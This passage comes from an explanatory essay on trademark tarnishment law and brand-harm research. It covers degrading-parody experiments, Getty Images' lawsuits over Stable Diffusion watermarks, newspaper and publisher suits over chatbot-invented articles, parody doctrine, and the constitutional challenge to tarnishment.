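| Linford and colleagues, five brands | not tested | 54.5% | 60.5% |

In the second film experiment, the degrading posters seem to have raised the choice of the targeted films by six points compared with people who had seen the originals twice, but not compared with people who had seen them once. A reluctance to repeat a choice could explain both this gain and the six-point gain for consumer brands, although it would not so easily explain the brands' higher strength ratings. It is safer to conclude that a brief look at a crude imitation did these brands no measurable harm than that it helped them.

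Other methods have given mixed results too. *Reading list* (Tushnet, 2016) describes a study in which the marketing researcher Christo Boshoff recorded electrical activity in people's brains and muscles as they looked at advertisements that mocked twelve well-known brands. According to Linford and colleagues, participants reacted more positively to the brands afterwards, but the advertisements were mild and humorous. But in another study, Boshoff and Hannelie Kruger found that sexual advertisements considerably weakened attitudes to four famous South African brands.

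### An adult shop called Chicks Fill A

Bedi and Reibstein suspected that earlier researchers had found no harm because they chose the wrong brands and gave people too little exposure to the degrading associations. In their own first experiments, which used a single advertisement per person, they tested 190 people with advertisements for Dogiva dog treats, Chewy Vuiton dog toys and an invented product called Dove Manure, and another 178 with advertisements for hot sauces named after toothpastes. None of these advertisements significantly lowered ratings of the original brands either. People who saw the Chewy Vuiton advertisement were, if anything, more eager to buy Louis Vuitton.

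The researchers then invented an adult shop called Chicks Fill A to test for harm to Chick-fil-A, a chicken restaurant chain that promotes itself as wholesome, religious and family-friendly. In an experiment with 154 people, those who browsed the shop's website rated Chick-fil-A as less wholesome than those who browsed an unrelated site did. Their ratings of its food were not significantly lower.

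Next, 171 people read four news articles that carried zero, one, four or eight banner advertisements for the shop. Ratings of Chick-fil-A were lower with four advertisements than with none, and the difference was greatest among conservatives. But ratings were highest with eight advertisements. Bedi and Reibstein think that eight advertisements revealed the purpose of the study. That is plausible, but the result still fits poorly with a theory that harm grows with exposure. Each group also had only about forty people.

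A repeat with 191 new participants, who saw either no advertisements or four, again found harm. Average liking for Chick-fil-A was 5.40 out of 7 without the advertisements and 4.78 with them. Some of the reported significance levels do not match the test statistics beside them, so the averages are the more useful result. Bedi and Reibstein also estimated that the fall in liking would cut the group's spending at the chain by about a quarter, but they did not observe lost sales. Their calculation assumes that someone whose rating drops from six to five will eat there only as often as people who already rated it five.

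Linford and colleagues used the same banner method with 321 people and found two effects. Very religious participants rated Chick-fil-A's sandwiches as less tasty (3.8 instead of 4.4 out of 5) after seeing advertisements for a satanic "666chicks" website, but less religious participants did not. Conservatives rated Skittles as more wholesome after seeing advertisements for cannabis Skittles, possibly because some of the advertisements described the sweets as "medicated".

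### Why the results differ

One reason is that degrading material does more damage when it contradicts a brand's reputation. Chick-fil-A sells itself partly on wholesomeness, whereas the film hero Jack Reacher has no reputation for purity. Bedi and Reibstein chose targets they expected to be vulnerable, and they acknowledge that this made them more likely to find harm. Their experiments are therefore evidence that tarnishment can happen, but not that it usually does.

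Attention may matter as well. People who study a poster for several seconds have time to notice that the imitation is separate from the original, while people reading an article may absorb an unpleasant connection from a banner in the margin without thinking about it. Psychologists call careful evaluation the central route to attitude change and reliance on quick cues the peripheral route. AI-made pictures in a social media feed are probably more like the banners than the posters, since people scroll past them quickly and may see the same one many times. But attitudes changed by the peripheral route tend to fade sooner and predict behaviour less well.

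The researchers also measured different outcomes. Buccafusco and colleagues asked which film people would choose, while Bedi and Reibstein put more weight on how wholesome, tasty or likeable people found a brand. Choices and ratings can move in opposite directions. An adult shop with a similar name might make Victoria's Secret seem more sexual and so attract some new customers. Bedi and Reibstein argue that ratings are the right measure because the statute refers to harm to reputation, not lost sales. That fits the wording of the law, but a drop of about half a point, measured minutes after people saw the advertisement, is a slight injury on which to base an injunction. Neither team tested its participants again days later, and Bedi and Reibstein expect the effect to fade unless people see the advertisements again.

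The evidence is mixed on whether familiarity protects a brand, as would be expected because years of experience build strong links in memory. Among people who had never heard of *Gone Girl*, 22 percent chose its sequel after seeing the pornographic poster, versus 43 and 48 percent in the comparison groups. But for *Jack Reacher*, the loss appeared among people who had heard of the film. If familiarity does protect brands, US dilution law excludes the more vulnerable ones by covering only famous marks. For example, a racist poster may be the first thing many people see about a little-known charity.

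### When surprise looks like damage

A badly designed experiment can find harm that does not exist. Beebe and colleagues demonstrated this for blurring, the form of dilution in which a mark loses distinctiveness. Earlier researchers had shown people advertisements for unlikely products, such as Heineken popcorn, and then timed them as they matched brands with their usual products and qualities. These people were slower and less accurate than people who had seen no such advertisements, which the researchers took as evidence of blurring.

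Beebe and colleagues suspected that the strange advertisements had simply made people cautious. They ran a similar test but showed the comparison group equally strange advertisements for other brands, and the differences in speed and accuracy were no longer significant. They also asked 2,012 people how strongly they associated Mercedes or Infiniti with words such as "cars" and "luxury". About half had first seen an advertisement for toothpaste under the car's name. On average, the advertisement did not weaken the associations, although the spread of answers showed some sign of an effect. NYU Stern, the business school where one of the researchers teaches, reports that people's choices did not change either.

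Disgust creates the same problem as surprise, since a revolting picture may affect how people answer any question that follows. The best comparison group for a tarnishment experiment would therefore see an equally revolting picture of a different brand. Bedi and Reibstein's comparison groups saw nothing offensive, but the researchers did check that the adult website had not lowered ratings of other restaurant chains, so a general bad mood is unlikely to explain their result. A company that commissions a survey for a lawsuit would need a similar safeguard.

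### When people believe the fake

In most of these experiments, participants could tell that the brand's owner had nothing to do with the degrading item. The Dove Manure advertisement even stated that the product was not associated with Dove soap. The weakest step in the theory of tarnishment is the claim that people transfer disgust from one thing to another, but a deceptive fake can do harm without that transfer. If someone thinks the rat video is real, it seems to give them a good reason to eat elsewhere.

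The nearest evidence comes from studies in which people formed a bad impression from something real, or something they had reason to accept as real. In studies that Linford and colleagues review, people who heard poor audiobook readings valued the underlying books less, and people who learned that an unpopular politician had used a song at a rally said they were less likely to stream or buy it. Bedi and Reibstein cite research on new products launched under existing brand names, which found that a harsh product sold under the Neutrogena name made Neutrogena soap seem less gentle. Other research of this kind found that well-known brands withstand their owners' failures fairly well. None of these studies used a forged video or a false accusation, so they cannot show how much damage either would do. Even so, there is better evidence for harm from what people believe than for harm from an association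 that nobody believes.

The two kinds of harm can be hard to separate outside the laboratory. In March 2021 the rapper Lil Nas X and the design studio MSCHF sold altered Nike shoes with satanic imagery and, supposedly, a drop of human blood in each. Nike, which had not approved the shoes, sued and quoted social media posts that expressed disgust and called for a boycott. Some of the people posting thought Nike must have given permission because its logo was so visible, so at least part of the anger was based on a mistake about Nike's role.

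This difference affects what labels and corrections can achieve. If viewers notice and trust a label saying that AI made the rat video, they should stop treating the video as evidence about the kitchen. They may still associate the restaurant with rats, but in most of the experiments an association caused little measurable harm when people did not believe it. A label would do almost nothing for the cartoon mascot's owner, because nobody believed the cartoon. Corrections that arrive later are less dependable. Psychologists have often found that a false claim keeps influencing people's judgements after they accept that it is false.

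### The Eli Lilly tweet

A fall in a company's share price after a fake does not prove that the fake caused it, though share prices may look like harder evidence than ratings. On 10 November 2022, someone with a purchased verification badge on Twitter posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. Lilly's shares fell by more than 4 percent the next day, and a story spread widely that the tweet had wiped billions of dollars off the company's value.

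The timing does not fit that story well. The tweet appeared while the stock market was open, and Lilly disowned it the same afternoon, so investors already had the correction when the shares fell. Shares in several other large drug companies also fell that day, although the wider market rose. To estimate the tweet's effect, an analyst would have to compare Lilly's share price with those of similar companies, preferably minute by minute, and attribute to the tweet only the movement unique to Lilly.

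Even if the tweet did cause the share price to fall, investors did not necessarily believe that insulin was free. The joke drew attention to the high price of insulin, and some investors may have worried about political pressure to lower it. A loss of that kind would come from public criticism of the company's actual prices.

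## Tarnishment claims against AI developers

A company that sells access to a generative model is a more promising target for a tarnishment claim than the people who make degrading pictures with it, because it runs a business and its own system puts other companies' marks on its output. Trademark owners have tried two theories against such companies. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, complained that an image generator put a garbled copy of its watermark on poor or indecent pictures. Several American newspapers complained that chatbots put their names on articles they had never published. Of these cases, only Getty's English claim went to trial on tarnishment, and Getty lost on that issue.

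### How a generator comes to draw a watermark

Getty Images' watermark spoils a picture for anyone who has not paid for it and shows whom to pay. Stability AI trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on captioned pictures from the internet, including watermarked ones from Getty. The finished model stores none of them. To make a picture, it starts with random noise and uses patterns learned in training to remove the noise step by step until the result fits the prompt. Many news photographs in the training data carried the Getty watermark, so the model could learn it as part of how news photographs look. A prompt containing the words "news photo" could then produce a new picture with a distorted "Getty Images" across it.

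Getty sued Stability in London, mainly over copyright, but dropped its claims about training and copied outputs shortly before closing submissions. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith (2025) decided the remaining claims in *Getty Images v Stability AI* on 4 November 2025. She found that at least one user in the United Kingdom had seen a watermark generated by early versions of the model. Getty therefore won on ordinary trademark infringement, which CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* calls a narrow success, limited to versions 1.x and 2.x.

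Getty's tarnishment claim relied on the British rule that protects marks with a reputation. Getty's reputation was strong, so the dispute was about injury. Getty alleged that the watermark could appear on pornography, violent pictures and propaganda. It also objected to distorted versions of its pictures, and argued that the public had until then taken the watermark as a sign that a photograph was genuine.

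### Nineteen watermarks

The expert witnesses agreed that the training data contained pornographic and violent pictures, and that a model trained on such data could produce similar ones. Stability's witnesses accepted that the model sometimes produced pornography. The model also sometimes produced watermarks, so Getty argued that it was likely to produce both in the same image.

Getty supported this argument with an experiment run for the lawsuit. One prompt asked for a news photo of a famous American singer at an awards ceremony, and another asked for the singer performing on stage. Neither mentioned nudity. Getty submitted 19 of the resulting pictures as evidence, all of which had watermarks and showed the singer partly undressed. Stability replied that at least 1,000 pictures of the singer had been produced in the litigation, and that only 19 had watermarks.

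At a rate of up to 1.9 percent, a popular product could produce many such pictures, but only if ordinary users typed similar prompts and got similar results. Smith could not know whether they did. The singer's name appeared in the first three captions on the list that the experiment started with, and whoever drew up the list did not give evidence. A Getty witness had also recently learned that Getty's own websites offered real explicit pictures of this singer. If the model had learned from those pictures to combine nudity with the watermark, the result might not apply to other celebrities.

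Nobody produced an example from outside the litigation. Smith accepted that ordinary watermarked pictures would be hard to find because users usually throw them away, but she would have expected complaints on social media or in Getty's customer records if innocent prompts had produced watermarked pornography. Stability's employees had discussed in internal messages how easily users could get around the filters, but none of them mentioned a pornographic picture with a watermark.

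People who wanted pornography would be less likely to complain, but Smith agreed with Stability that they would have no rational basis for thinking a stray watermark meant Getty condoned it. This reasoning concerns the person who typed the prompt. Someone who later saw the picture elsewhere might interpret the watermark differently, though Getty had no example of that either.

Getty's witness testified that even one such picture in the real world could be a problem for the brand. He explained that by "real risk" he meant the severity of the damage, not its probability. Smith accepted this evidence but found the case "too theoretical" because the court could not tell whether anything similar had ever happened outside the experiment.

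She also refused to infer that the model must sometimes have produced pornography with a watermark just because it could produce each. The refusal makes statistical sense. If, for example, one picture in a hundred had a watermark, one in a hundred showed nudity, and the two were unrelated, about one picture in ten thousand would have both. But they may well be related, since people looking for pornography have little reason to ask for a "news photo". The true figure could be far lower, or it could be higher if some training pictures combined the two.

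Another difficulty was that the 19 pictures came from downloaded copies of the model. For versions 1.x, Stability was responsible only for pictures that people made through its own online services, where it could apply filters, so the experiment was direct evidence only for version 2.1. The claims about violence and propaganda had even less support. The experiment produced no such pictures, and Getty's one example, a picture of Donald Trump, came from a version that was not part of the case.

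Smith did not reject the theory, and wrote that if British users had inadvertently generated watermarked pornography, it "would plainly provide good and persuasive evidence of tarnishment". A future claimant with real examples of such output could rely on that statement.

### Poor pictures under a good name

Getty's complaint about distorted pictures had a similar problem. As first pleaded, it depended on the model having copied and spoiled particular photographs, but Getty had dropped its claim about copying. The argument about deepfakes failed because nobody showed that anyone had used the model's pictures to spread false information.

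Getty's remaining argument was that bad pictures harm a company known for good ones. It showed the court two pictures, one supposedly of an MTV awards show and the other of Barack Obama. Both were badly distorted, and each bore two mangled watermarks. Smith accepted that low-quality pictures could damage Getty's reputation if people thought they came from Getty, and that some outputs might be realistic enough for people to think so.

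A picture could do this kind of harm only if it and its watermark were clear enough for viewers to connect them with Getty, but the picture was poor enough to make Getty's photography look bad. Because the pictures vary, a court has to look at each one to decide whether it meets both conditions. Smith did not know how many harmful pictures the model had made, or how often users included the words "news photo", so she could not find tarnishment on this ground either.

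The judge also noted that there was no evidence that consumers' economic behaviour had changed. The judgment does little to settle whether tarnishment requires such evidence, because the claim had already failed for lack of real examples.

The tarnishment ruling is not part of the appeal that followed. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Smith (2025) refused Stability permission in December 2025 to appeal the findings of trademark infringement, which Popple and Acton (2026) describe as "limited and historic". She allowed Getty to appeal on whether the model itself is an "infringing copy" under copyright law. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* also describes Getty's appeal as one about copyright. All the relevant versions of the model had been retired by the December hearing.

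### Getty's second case, in California

Getty had also sued Stability in Delaware in February 2023. It withdrew that case in August 2025 and filed a new one in California the same day. In *Getty Images (US), Inc. v. Stability AI, Ltd* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on Stability's motion to dismiss on 23 April 2026 and allowed Getty's claims for trademark infringement and dilution to proceed. A judge deciding such a motion assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether they support a plausible claim.

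The dilution section of the order addresses only one element, fame. Getty had alleged 2.8 billion searches a year on its website and more than 708,000 customers in over 200 countries. It had used its name since 1995 and owned eight registered trademarks. Getty gave no figures on how many consumers recognized its mark, but the court found it plausible that Getty was a household name. The court contrasted Getty with Pinterest, which had failed to prove fame at a 2015 trial despite having 25 million monthly users.

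In its order, the court did not specify whether Getty's claim concerns tarnishment, blurring or both. It also did not consider whether anyone thinks less of Getty after seeing a garbled watermark, or whether the exclusion for noncommercial use applies. The ruling therefore shows that a provider can face a dilution claim over its outputs, without establishing that the claim has merit.

Fame may be harder to prove at trial. The statute requires recognition by the general public, and Getty's customers are largely media outlets, advertising agencies and companies. The Ninth Circuit's later ruling in the dog toy case binds the California court and requires proof that each mark is famous, but much of what Getty alleged describes the business as a whole. After that ruling, Getty will probably also need evidence of how consumers react to these watermarks.

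The noncommercial exclusion is hard to apply here. Stability could argue that a generated picture, like the song about Barbie, does not propose a sale, even if a subscriber paid for it. Getty could reply that the song used Barbie's name to make a point, whereas nobody chose the watermark or meant anything by it. That reply is reasonable because the 2002 decision interpreted the exclusion as protection for speech. But the statute's text covers any noncommercial use, whether or not it expresses something.

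Another part of the order suggests that Getty may struggle to recover money for tarnishment. The court dismissed, with leave to amend, a claim that Stability had supplied false copyright information. The complaint plausibly alleged that Stability knew about the distorted watermarks, but it did not show that Stability intended them to help or hide copyright infringement, because Getty appeared to concede that they were by-products of training. A provider that would prefer its pictures to have no watermarks is also unlikely to have the willful intent required for a monetary award for tarnishment, so an injunction may be the most that Getty can get.

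### Articles that the newspapers never published

A chatbot may invent an article, or misreport a real one, and name a newspaper as the source. The New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune, the Mercury News and the Denver Post alleged in a lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft that such errors tarnished their trademarks by placing them on "lower-quality and inaccurate writing".

This theory avoids some of Getty's problems. A chatbot spells a newspaper's name correctly, so nobody has to compare a distorted mark with the original. The alleged harm also contradicts what the newspaper's brand stands for, which is reliable reporting. That kind of contradiction seemed to make damage more likely in the experiments on brand harm.

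The claims survived their first challenge in April 2025, when the US District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation*. As in California, the ruling on the federal claim addressed only fame, the one element that OpenAI had contested. Judge Sidney Stein relied on more than a century of publication, circulation in all 50 states and many Pulitzer Prizes. Microsoft challenged only the newspapers' claim under New York's own dilution law, arguing that the law unconstitutionally regulated business in other states. Stein rejected this argument because the law did not discriminate against out-of-state businesses. He did not have to decide whether a false attribution makes readers think less of a newspaper.

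Stein looked at fame more strictly in a related case brought by Ziff Davis, which publishes websites about technology, games and health. In December 2025, Stein considered seven of its marks and found only MASHABLE plausibly famous (Stein, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*). Ziff Davis alleged that the Mashable site had earned its awards and its 12.9 million monthly visitors "under the MASHABLE Mark". For the other six marks, including CNET and IGN, it described the publications as popular but did not connect that popularity to the marks. Those six sites had between 3.2 million and 23.9 million monthly visitors, and at least one had more than Mashable, so the difference lay largely in how the lawyers had written the complaint.

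The plaintiffs dropped their dilution claims before any court had ruled on the alleged harm. In August 2026, Stein dismissed the claims of the New York Times and the Daily News group with prejudice, so they cannot bring them again. *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers* (Whitford, 2026) reported the ruling on 6 August, focusing mainly on Stein's refusal to let the newspapers expand their copyright claims against Microsoft. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* quotes the orders. Stein also dismissed Ziff Davis's active dilution claims with prejudice. He dismissed its claims about newer models, including GPT-5, which had been on hold, without prejudice, so Ziff Davis could bring those again.

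### Passing off in the Cohere case

Another group of publishers complained about invented articles without relying on dilution. In February 2025, 14 news and magazine publishers, including The Guardian, Forbes and The Atlantic, sued the Canadian AI company Cohere (Tobitt, 2025, *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere*). They alleged that Cohere's language model, Command, invented news articles and attributed them to real publishers under those publishers' registered trademarks (Thompson Coburn, 2025, *Cited and Indicted*). They claimed trademark infringement and false designation of origin, a federal claim for misleading buyers about where goods or services come from. In November 2025, McMahon refused to dismiss these claims, along with the copyright claims that Cohere had challenged (McMahon, 2025, *Advance Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc*).

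The publishers' brief, *Memo of Law in Opp. to Motion to Dismiss* (2025), called Cohere's conduct "passing off". Passing off means presenting one's own product as someone else's, as when a watchmaker puts a famous name on a cheap watch. Reverse passing off means presenting someone else's product as one's own. The label matters because the Supreme Court held in *Dastar* (2003) that the "origin" of goods means the producer of the goods offered for sale, not the author of the ideas or words in them.

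*Dastar* prevents a publisher from using trademark law to complain that someone copied its work without credit, which is called reverse passing off. The publisher has to rely on copyright instead. An invented article is the opposite case, because the text is Cohere's product and the publisher's name on it suggests that the publisher produced it. The California court cited the *Cohere* ruling and used the same distinction when it allowed Getty to pursue a claim of false designation of origin over the distorted watermarks.

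This claim has clear advantages over tarnishment for a newspaper. The newspaper does not need to be a household name, so a small local paper could bring the claim. It also doesn't have to prove that people transfer their disgust from one thing to another, because a reader who sees an invented report under The Guardian's name may believe that The Guardian published it. The newspapers' tarnishment theory seems to depend on the same belief, since a reader who knows the chatbot made up the article has little reason to think less of the newspaper.

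The publishers still have to prove that confusion is likely. Cohere could argue that its users know chatbots make mistakes, or that naming a source is an ordinary way of referring to it. The claim also covers only false labels on someone's product. It would not help the owner of the mascot in the war-criminal cartoon, because nobody thinks the owner drew it.

### Proof when outputs are private

Trademark cases used to begin with a product that anyone could buy and bring to court. Jack Daniel's, for example, could show the judge a rubber dog toy that was identical to every other copy. A model's outputs usually appear on one person's screen, differ each time, and may disappear when the user closes the window. The owner of a mark can test the model, but the tests show only what it can produce, not what other users have seen.

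Courts have given such tests very different weight. In the Ziff Davis case, OpenAI objected that only the publisher's own lawyers or experts had made ChatGPT reproduce its articles without copyright information. Stein held that these tests made it plausible that other users had received similar copies. Smith, in England, refused to infer from Getty's experiment that anything similar had happened to real users. The rulings are compatible because Stein was deciding whether a copyright-related claim could go forward, and Smith was deciding after a trial whether Getty had proved an injury. An owner's own prompts may therefore be enough to start an American lawsuit but not to win it.

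To fill the gap, the owner could estimate how often the harmful output occurs. It would need to know how many outputs people generated in the relevant country, what share of them came from prompts like those in its tests, and how often such prompts produced the harmful output. Getty had a figure only for the last, and only for one singer. If the rate of 1.9 percent applied to comparable prompts from British users, 50,000 prompts would have produced about 950 such pictures, and 50 prompts about one. Smith remarked several times that Getty had offered no analysis of probability, which suggests that she might have given weight to a sound one.

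A provider that runs the model on its own servers may have records of real use. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to hand over 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and articles. In the same litigation, Stein upheld an order for 20 million anonymized ChatGPT logs over OpenAI's privacy objections. The plaintiffs wanted these records for their copyright claims, but similar records could help prove false attribution. A newspaper could search a random sample for answers that name it as a source and compare them with its archive. In a sample of 20 million, an error that occurs once in a million answers should appear about 20 times.

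Pictures are harder to count, because someone has to judge whether each distorted watermark is legible and whether the picture is degrading. Getty's California complaint cites several users who reported distorted watermarks, which shows that they occur but not how often. If people have downloaded a model, there may be no central record of the pictures it produces, so a trademark owner may have the least evidence about the models whose safeguards are easiest to remove.

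Counting outputs in the logs would still not prove harm to reputation. Logs record what the model produced and sometimes how the user replied, but rarely what the user thought of the company afterwards. The trademark owner would also need a survey comparing people's reactions to typical outputs from the logs, with and without the mark.

Frequency is much less of a problem once a particular item is public. The restaurant chain can show a court the rat video itself, and the platform may count its views. If the chain instead sued the provider because its model tends to make such videos, it would need the kind of evidence Getty lacked.

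The regional firm in the false chatbot case may have a saved copy of the answer, but neither theory applies, because the chatbot named the firm as the subject of the answer and not as its author. If the chatbot had attributed the fraud story to a real newspaper, the newspaper might have a claim for passing off. The firm would not have that claim, even though it suffered the greater injury, and would need one based on the falsity of the story.

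## Parody and free expression in trademark disputes

People who degrade a company's logo or mascot often defend the use as parody. American courts still consider that defense, but since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products*, a case about a dog toy, parody no longer automatically exempts people who use it as their own brand. Trademark statutes elsewhere seldom mention parody, so judges must decide how to weigh it against the interests of a well-known mark's owner.

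### Parody, satire and hoax

A parody imitates something closely enough for the audience to recognize the original, while showing that it is not the real thing. The joke depends on both the resemblance and the difference. In the dog toy ruling, *VIP Products, LLC v. Jack Daniel's Properties, Inc*, Smith (2026) quoted an older decision, under which a parodic mark depends on its difference from the original, "presumably a humorous difference".

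Satire is broader than parody. It ridicules people, institutions or habits, and may borrow a song or a logo without commenting on it. The Supreme Court explained the difference in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), a copyright case about the rap group 2 Live Crew's version of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman". The group had released it after the music publisher refused permission, with new lyrics about a hairy, unfaithful woman. Justice David Souter wrote that a parody has some claim to borrow from its target because it has to imitate the target to make its point, while satire can stand on its own and so needs another reason to borrow. The Court thought listeners could reasonably hear the rap version as a comment on the innocence of the original, and sent the case back for evidence about its effect on the market.

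Souter added that copyright law offers a remedy when a copy replaces the original, but not when a parody destroys demand for the original by making it look ridiculous, as a harsh review might. Parody is harder to accommodate in tarnishment law, because loss of reputation is the injury that the trademark owner complains of.

The Court of Justice of the European Union adopted a looser definition of parody in *Deckmyn* (2014). A politician from the Flemish party Vlaams Belang had handed out calendars whose cover altered a well-known comic book cover to attack immigration. The court held that a parody must evoke an existing work, differ noticeably from it and express humour or mockery, but need not be about that work. Much of what Souter would call satire therefore counts as parody in European copyright law. The court also required a fair balance between the parodist's freedom of expression and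 the owner's interests, including the interest in not being associated with a discriminatory message. According to *Parody (and freedom of expression) as a defence to trade mark infringement* (Nagk, Henry and colleagues, 2026), this reasoning has indirectly influenced trademark cases.

A hoax is also an imitation, but its maker presents it as genuine and needs the audience to believe it. The forged Uber badge was a hoax, but the fake posters for a Pixar film about the Holocaust were not, because the joke relied on viewers knowing that Pixar would never make such a film. It is less clear whether the posters parodied Pixar or merely used its name to shock.

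The best-known American case about an obvious fake began in November 1983, when the pornographic magazine Hustler printed an imitation of an advertisement for the liqueur Campari. In the real campaign, celebrities talked about their "first time" drinking it. In Hustler's version, the preacher Jerry Falwell recalled a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. Hustler added small print at the bottom of the page saying not to take it seriously. Falwell sued. The jury rejected his libel claim because nobody could reasonably have understood the page as describing real events, but it awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress.

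In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Jerry Falwell's award for emotional distress over a parody. It held that a public figure cannot recover for distress caused by such a publication without proving that it contained a false statement of fact made with actual malice. The Court reasoned that if jurors could punish speech for being outrageous, they could punish opinions they disliked. The decision protects even very cruel jokes, but it relies on the jury's finding that readers could not reasonably have taken the parody as fact.

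Under Souter's later distinction between parody and satire, Hustler's page parodied Campari's advertising only in form and satirized Falwell, so a single item can be both. In both cases, the Court considered what a reasonable audience would perceive. A maker who intended a joke may therefore be in the same position as a hoaxer if reasonable viewers would have taken the joke as fact.

### The constitutional challenge to tarnishment

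Falwell's lawsuit was about a person's feelings, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment allows a company to stop speech because it harms a trademark's reputation. VIP Products, the toy's maker, tried to raise that issue after the 2023 decision. Bloomberg Law's *US Asked if Trademark Tarnishment Constitutional in Dog Toy Case* (2024) reported that Judge McNamee asked the US attorney general for a view. The government intervened to defend the statute, but McNamee ruled that VIP had raised the argument too late because it was not in the company's original pleadings. VIP repeated the argument on appeal. *Jack Daniel's Toy TM Win Violates Free Speech, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2025) summarized VIP's complaint as viewpoint discrimination over "mild poo jokes".

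The argument has four steps:

1. The tarnishment provision restricts speech. A joke on a label expresses something, and an injunction orders the speaker to stop.
2. The provision applies only to uses that harm the reputation of a famous mark. Someone whose use makes people think better of the mark cannot be liable for tarnishment.
3. A law that allows people to flatter a subject but not to ridicule it discriminates by viewpoint.
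4. The First Amendment forbids viewpoint discrimination, in trademark law as elsewhere.

Two Supreme Court decisions about trademark registration support the last step. Simon Tam chose the name of his band, The Slants, to reclaim a slur against Asians. The trademark office refused to register it under a clause barring marks that "may disparage" people, institutions, beliefs or national symbols. The Court struck down the clause in *Matal v. Tam* (2017). In a letter to an appeals court that year, the U.S. government (2017) acknowledged the holding that the clause discriminated by viewpoint and was invalid on its face, but continued to defend the neighbouring ban on scandalous marks. In *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), a case about a clothing label called FUCT, the Court struck down that ban too, because the ban favoured ideas in line with conventional morality over ideas hostile to it.

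Tam and the clothing company could have kept using their names without registration. Even so, Moore's opinion for the lower court in Tam's case, *In RE:TAM en Banc*, treated it as a basic principle that the government may not penalize private speech because it disapproves of the message, even with a penalty milder than a ban. An injunction against tarnishment is a ban, so if refusing to register a disparaging mark is unconstitutional, it seems odd that a court may order someone to stop using one.

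Comparing tarnishment with defamation strengthens the case against the statute. Defamation law also applies only to speech that harms a reputation, but it requires the speech to be false. Tushnet (2023) warned the Supreme Court in *Brief of Amici Curiae First Amendment Professors in Support of Respondent* that the distillery's position would create a "super-defamation law" without the requirements of falsity and reputational harm. The objection about falsity applies fully to tarnishment, but the one about harm has been less convincing at least since August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit demanded specific evidence that the marks' reputation was likely to suffer. The brief's preferred remedy is for an insulted brand owner to respond with its own speech.

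The federal government opposed the challenge again in January 2026 (Varona, 2026, *US Backs Tarnishment Provision Constitutionality At 9th Circ*). A defender of the statute would probably do best to attack the third step, from harm to viewpoint, by arguing that the law concerns an effect on consumers rather than what the speaker thinks. The provision does not mention any opinion. A pornographer who borrows a famous name may admire the brand, and a seller of shoddy goods may have no view of it, but either can tarnish the mark.

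The difficulty with this reply is that the justices struck down the disparagement clause even though it protected all groups equally and Tam admired the people his band's name supposedly disparaged. They considered it viewpoint discrimination to penalize a message because it gives offence. When the alleged harm to a whiskey's reputation is disgust at a joke, the harm is hard to separate from the message. The reply works much better for shoddy goods, where the harm comes from the quality of a product.

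Another defence relies on *Vidal v. Elster* (2024). Steve Elster tried to register "Trump too small" for T-shirts, and the trademark office refused because the law bars registration of a living person's name without consent. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the refusal, though the justices disagreed about the reasons. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the rule depended on a mark's content but not its viewpoint, since it applied to flattering and insulting uses alike. The Court did not apply the demanding test it usually applies to content-based laws, because trademark law has always required officials to look at content and restrictions on the use of names had a long history.

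*Elster* weakens any argument that trademark rules are suspect merely because they depend on content. It does not help the government much if the tarnishment provision discriminates by viewpoint, because Justice Thomas distinguished *Tam* and *Brunetti* on that ground. *Elster*'s historical argument is also weaker for tarnishment, because the first state dilution statute dates only from 1947. A somewhat more useful precedent for the government is a 1987 decision that allowed the US Olympic Committee to stop a group from calling its event the "Gay Olympic Games", under a statute that did not require confusion. But that statute, like the rule in *Elster*, covered admiring uses as well as mocking ones.

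The government could also point out that the provision reaches little speech once courts apply its exclusions for news, noncommercial use and most parody. It then largely covers the branding of goods, which legislators have more freedom to regulate than political or artistic speech. This is a fair point about scope, but a brand name can also express an opinion, as the name of Tam's band did.

The challengers seem to have the stronger argument when the objection is to an offensive message, and the government seems to have it when the objection is to an inferior or illegal product. A court could split the provision along those lines. The Ninth Circuit did not have to choose, because Smith ordered judgment for VIP on the evidence and expressly left VIP's constitutional argument unaddressed, so another defendant can raise it. A ruling against the statute would change little for most makers of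 AI-generated mockery, because they sell nothing and already fall within the noncommercial exclusion.

### IKEA and a plan for asylum policy

In November 2022 Vlaams Belang presented proposals to tighten Belgian asylum and immigration policy under the title "IKEA-PLAN – Immigratie Kan Echt Anders" ("Immigration Really Can Be Different"). The initials of the Dutch slogan spell IKEA. HGF's *When Retail Branding Meets Politics* (2025) describes a document in the style of an IKEA assembly manual, with blue and yellow colours, thick lettering, simple cartoon figures and the company's logo. The party launched it at a press conference and shared the recording on social media. IKEA sued Vrijheidsfonds, the association that had run the campaign and had also been a party to the *Deckmyn* case.

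Vrijheidsfonds admitted that it had used the marks without permission to give its message more force. In its defence, it argued that political speech and political parody amounted to due cause, which excuses the use of a reputed mark in EU law. The legislation does not define due cause, so the Belgian court asked the Court of Justice whether free expression could qualify and, if so, which criteria to apply. It suggested several, including any commercial purpose, the social relevance of the message, how widely the message had spread, the damage to the mark's image, and how much effort was made to avoid implying a connection with the owner.

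Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose role was to propose a solution before the judges ruled, delivered his opinion in November 2025. IPPT's *AG* (2025) records that he accepted that due cause could protect free expression. But he thought that if a political programme raised no issue about the mark, its owner or the owner's products, the owner did not have to tolerate the use unless its contribution to public debate outweighed the attempt to exploit the mark's reputation for that programme. The law firm D Young & Co took this to mean that a speaker cannot rely on free expression when a campaign borrows a famous mark simply to attract attention. Wolters Kluwer's *Awaiting the CJEU's judgment in IKEA (C-298/23)* had argued against taking freedom of expression into account when interpreting the rule.

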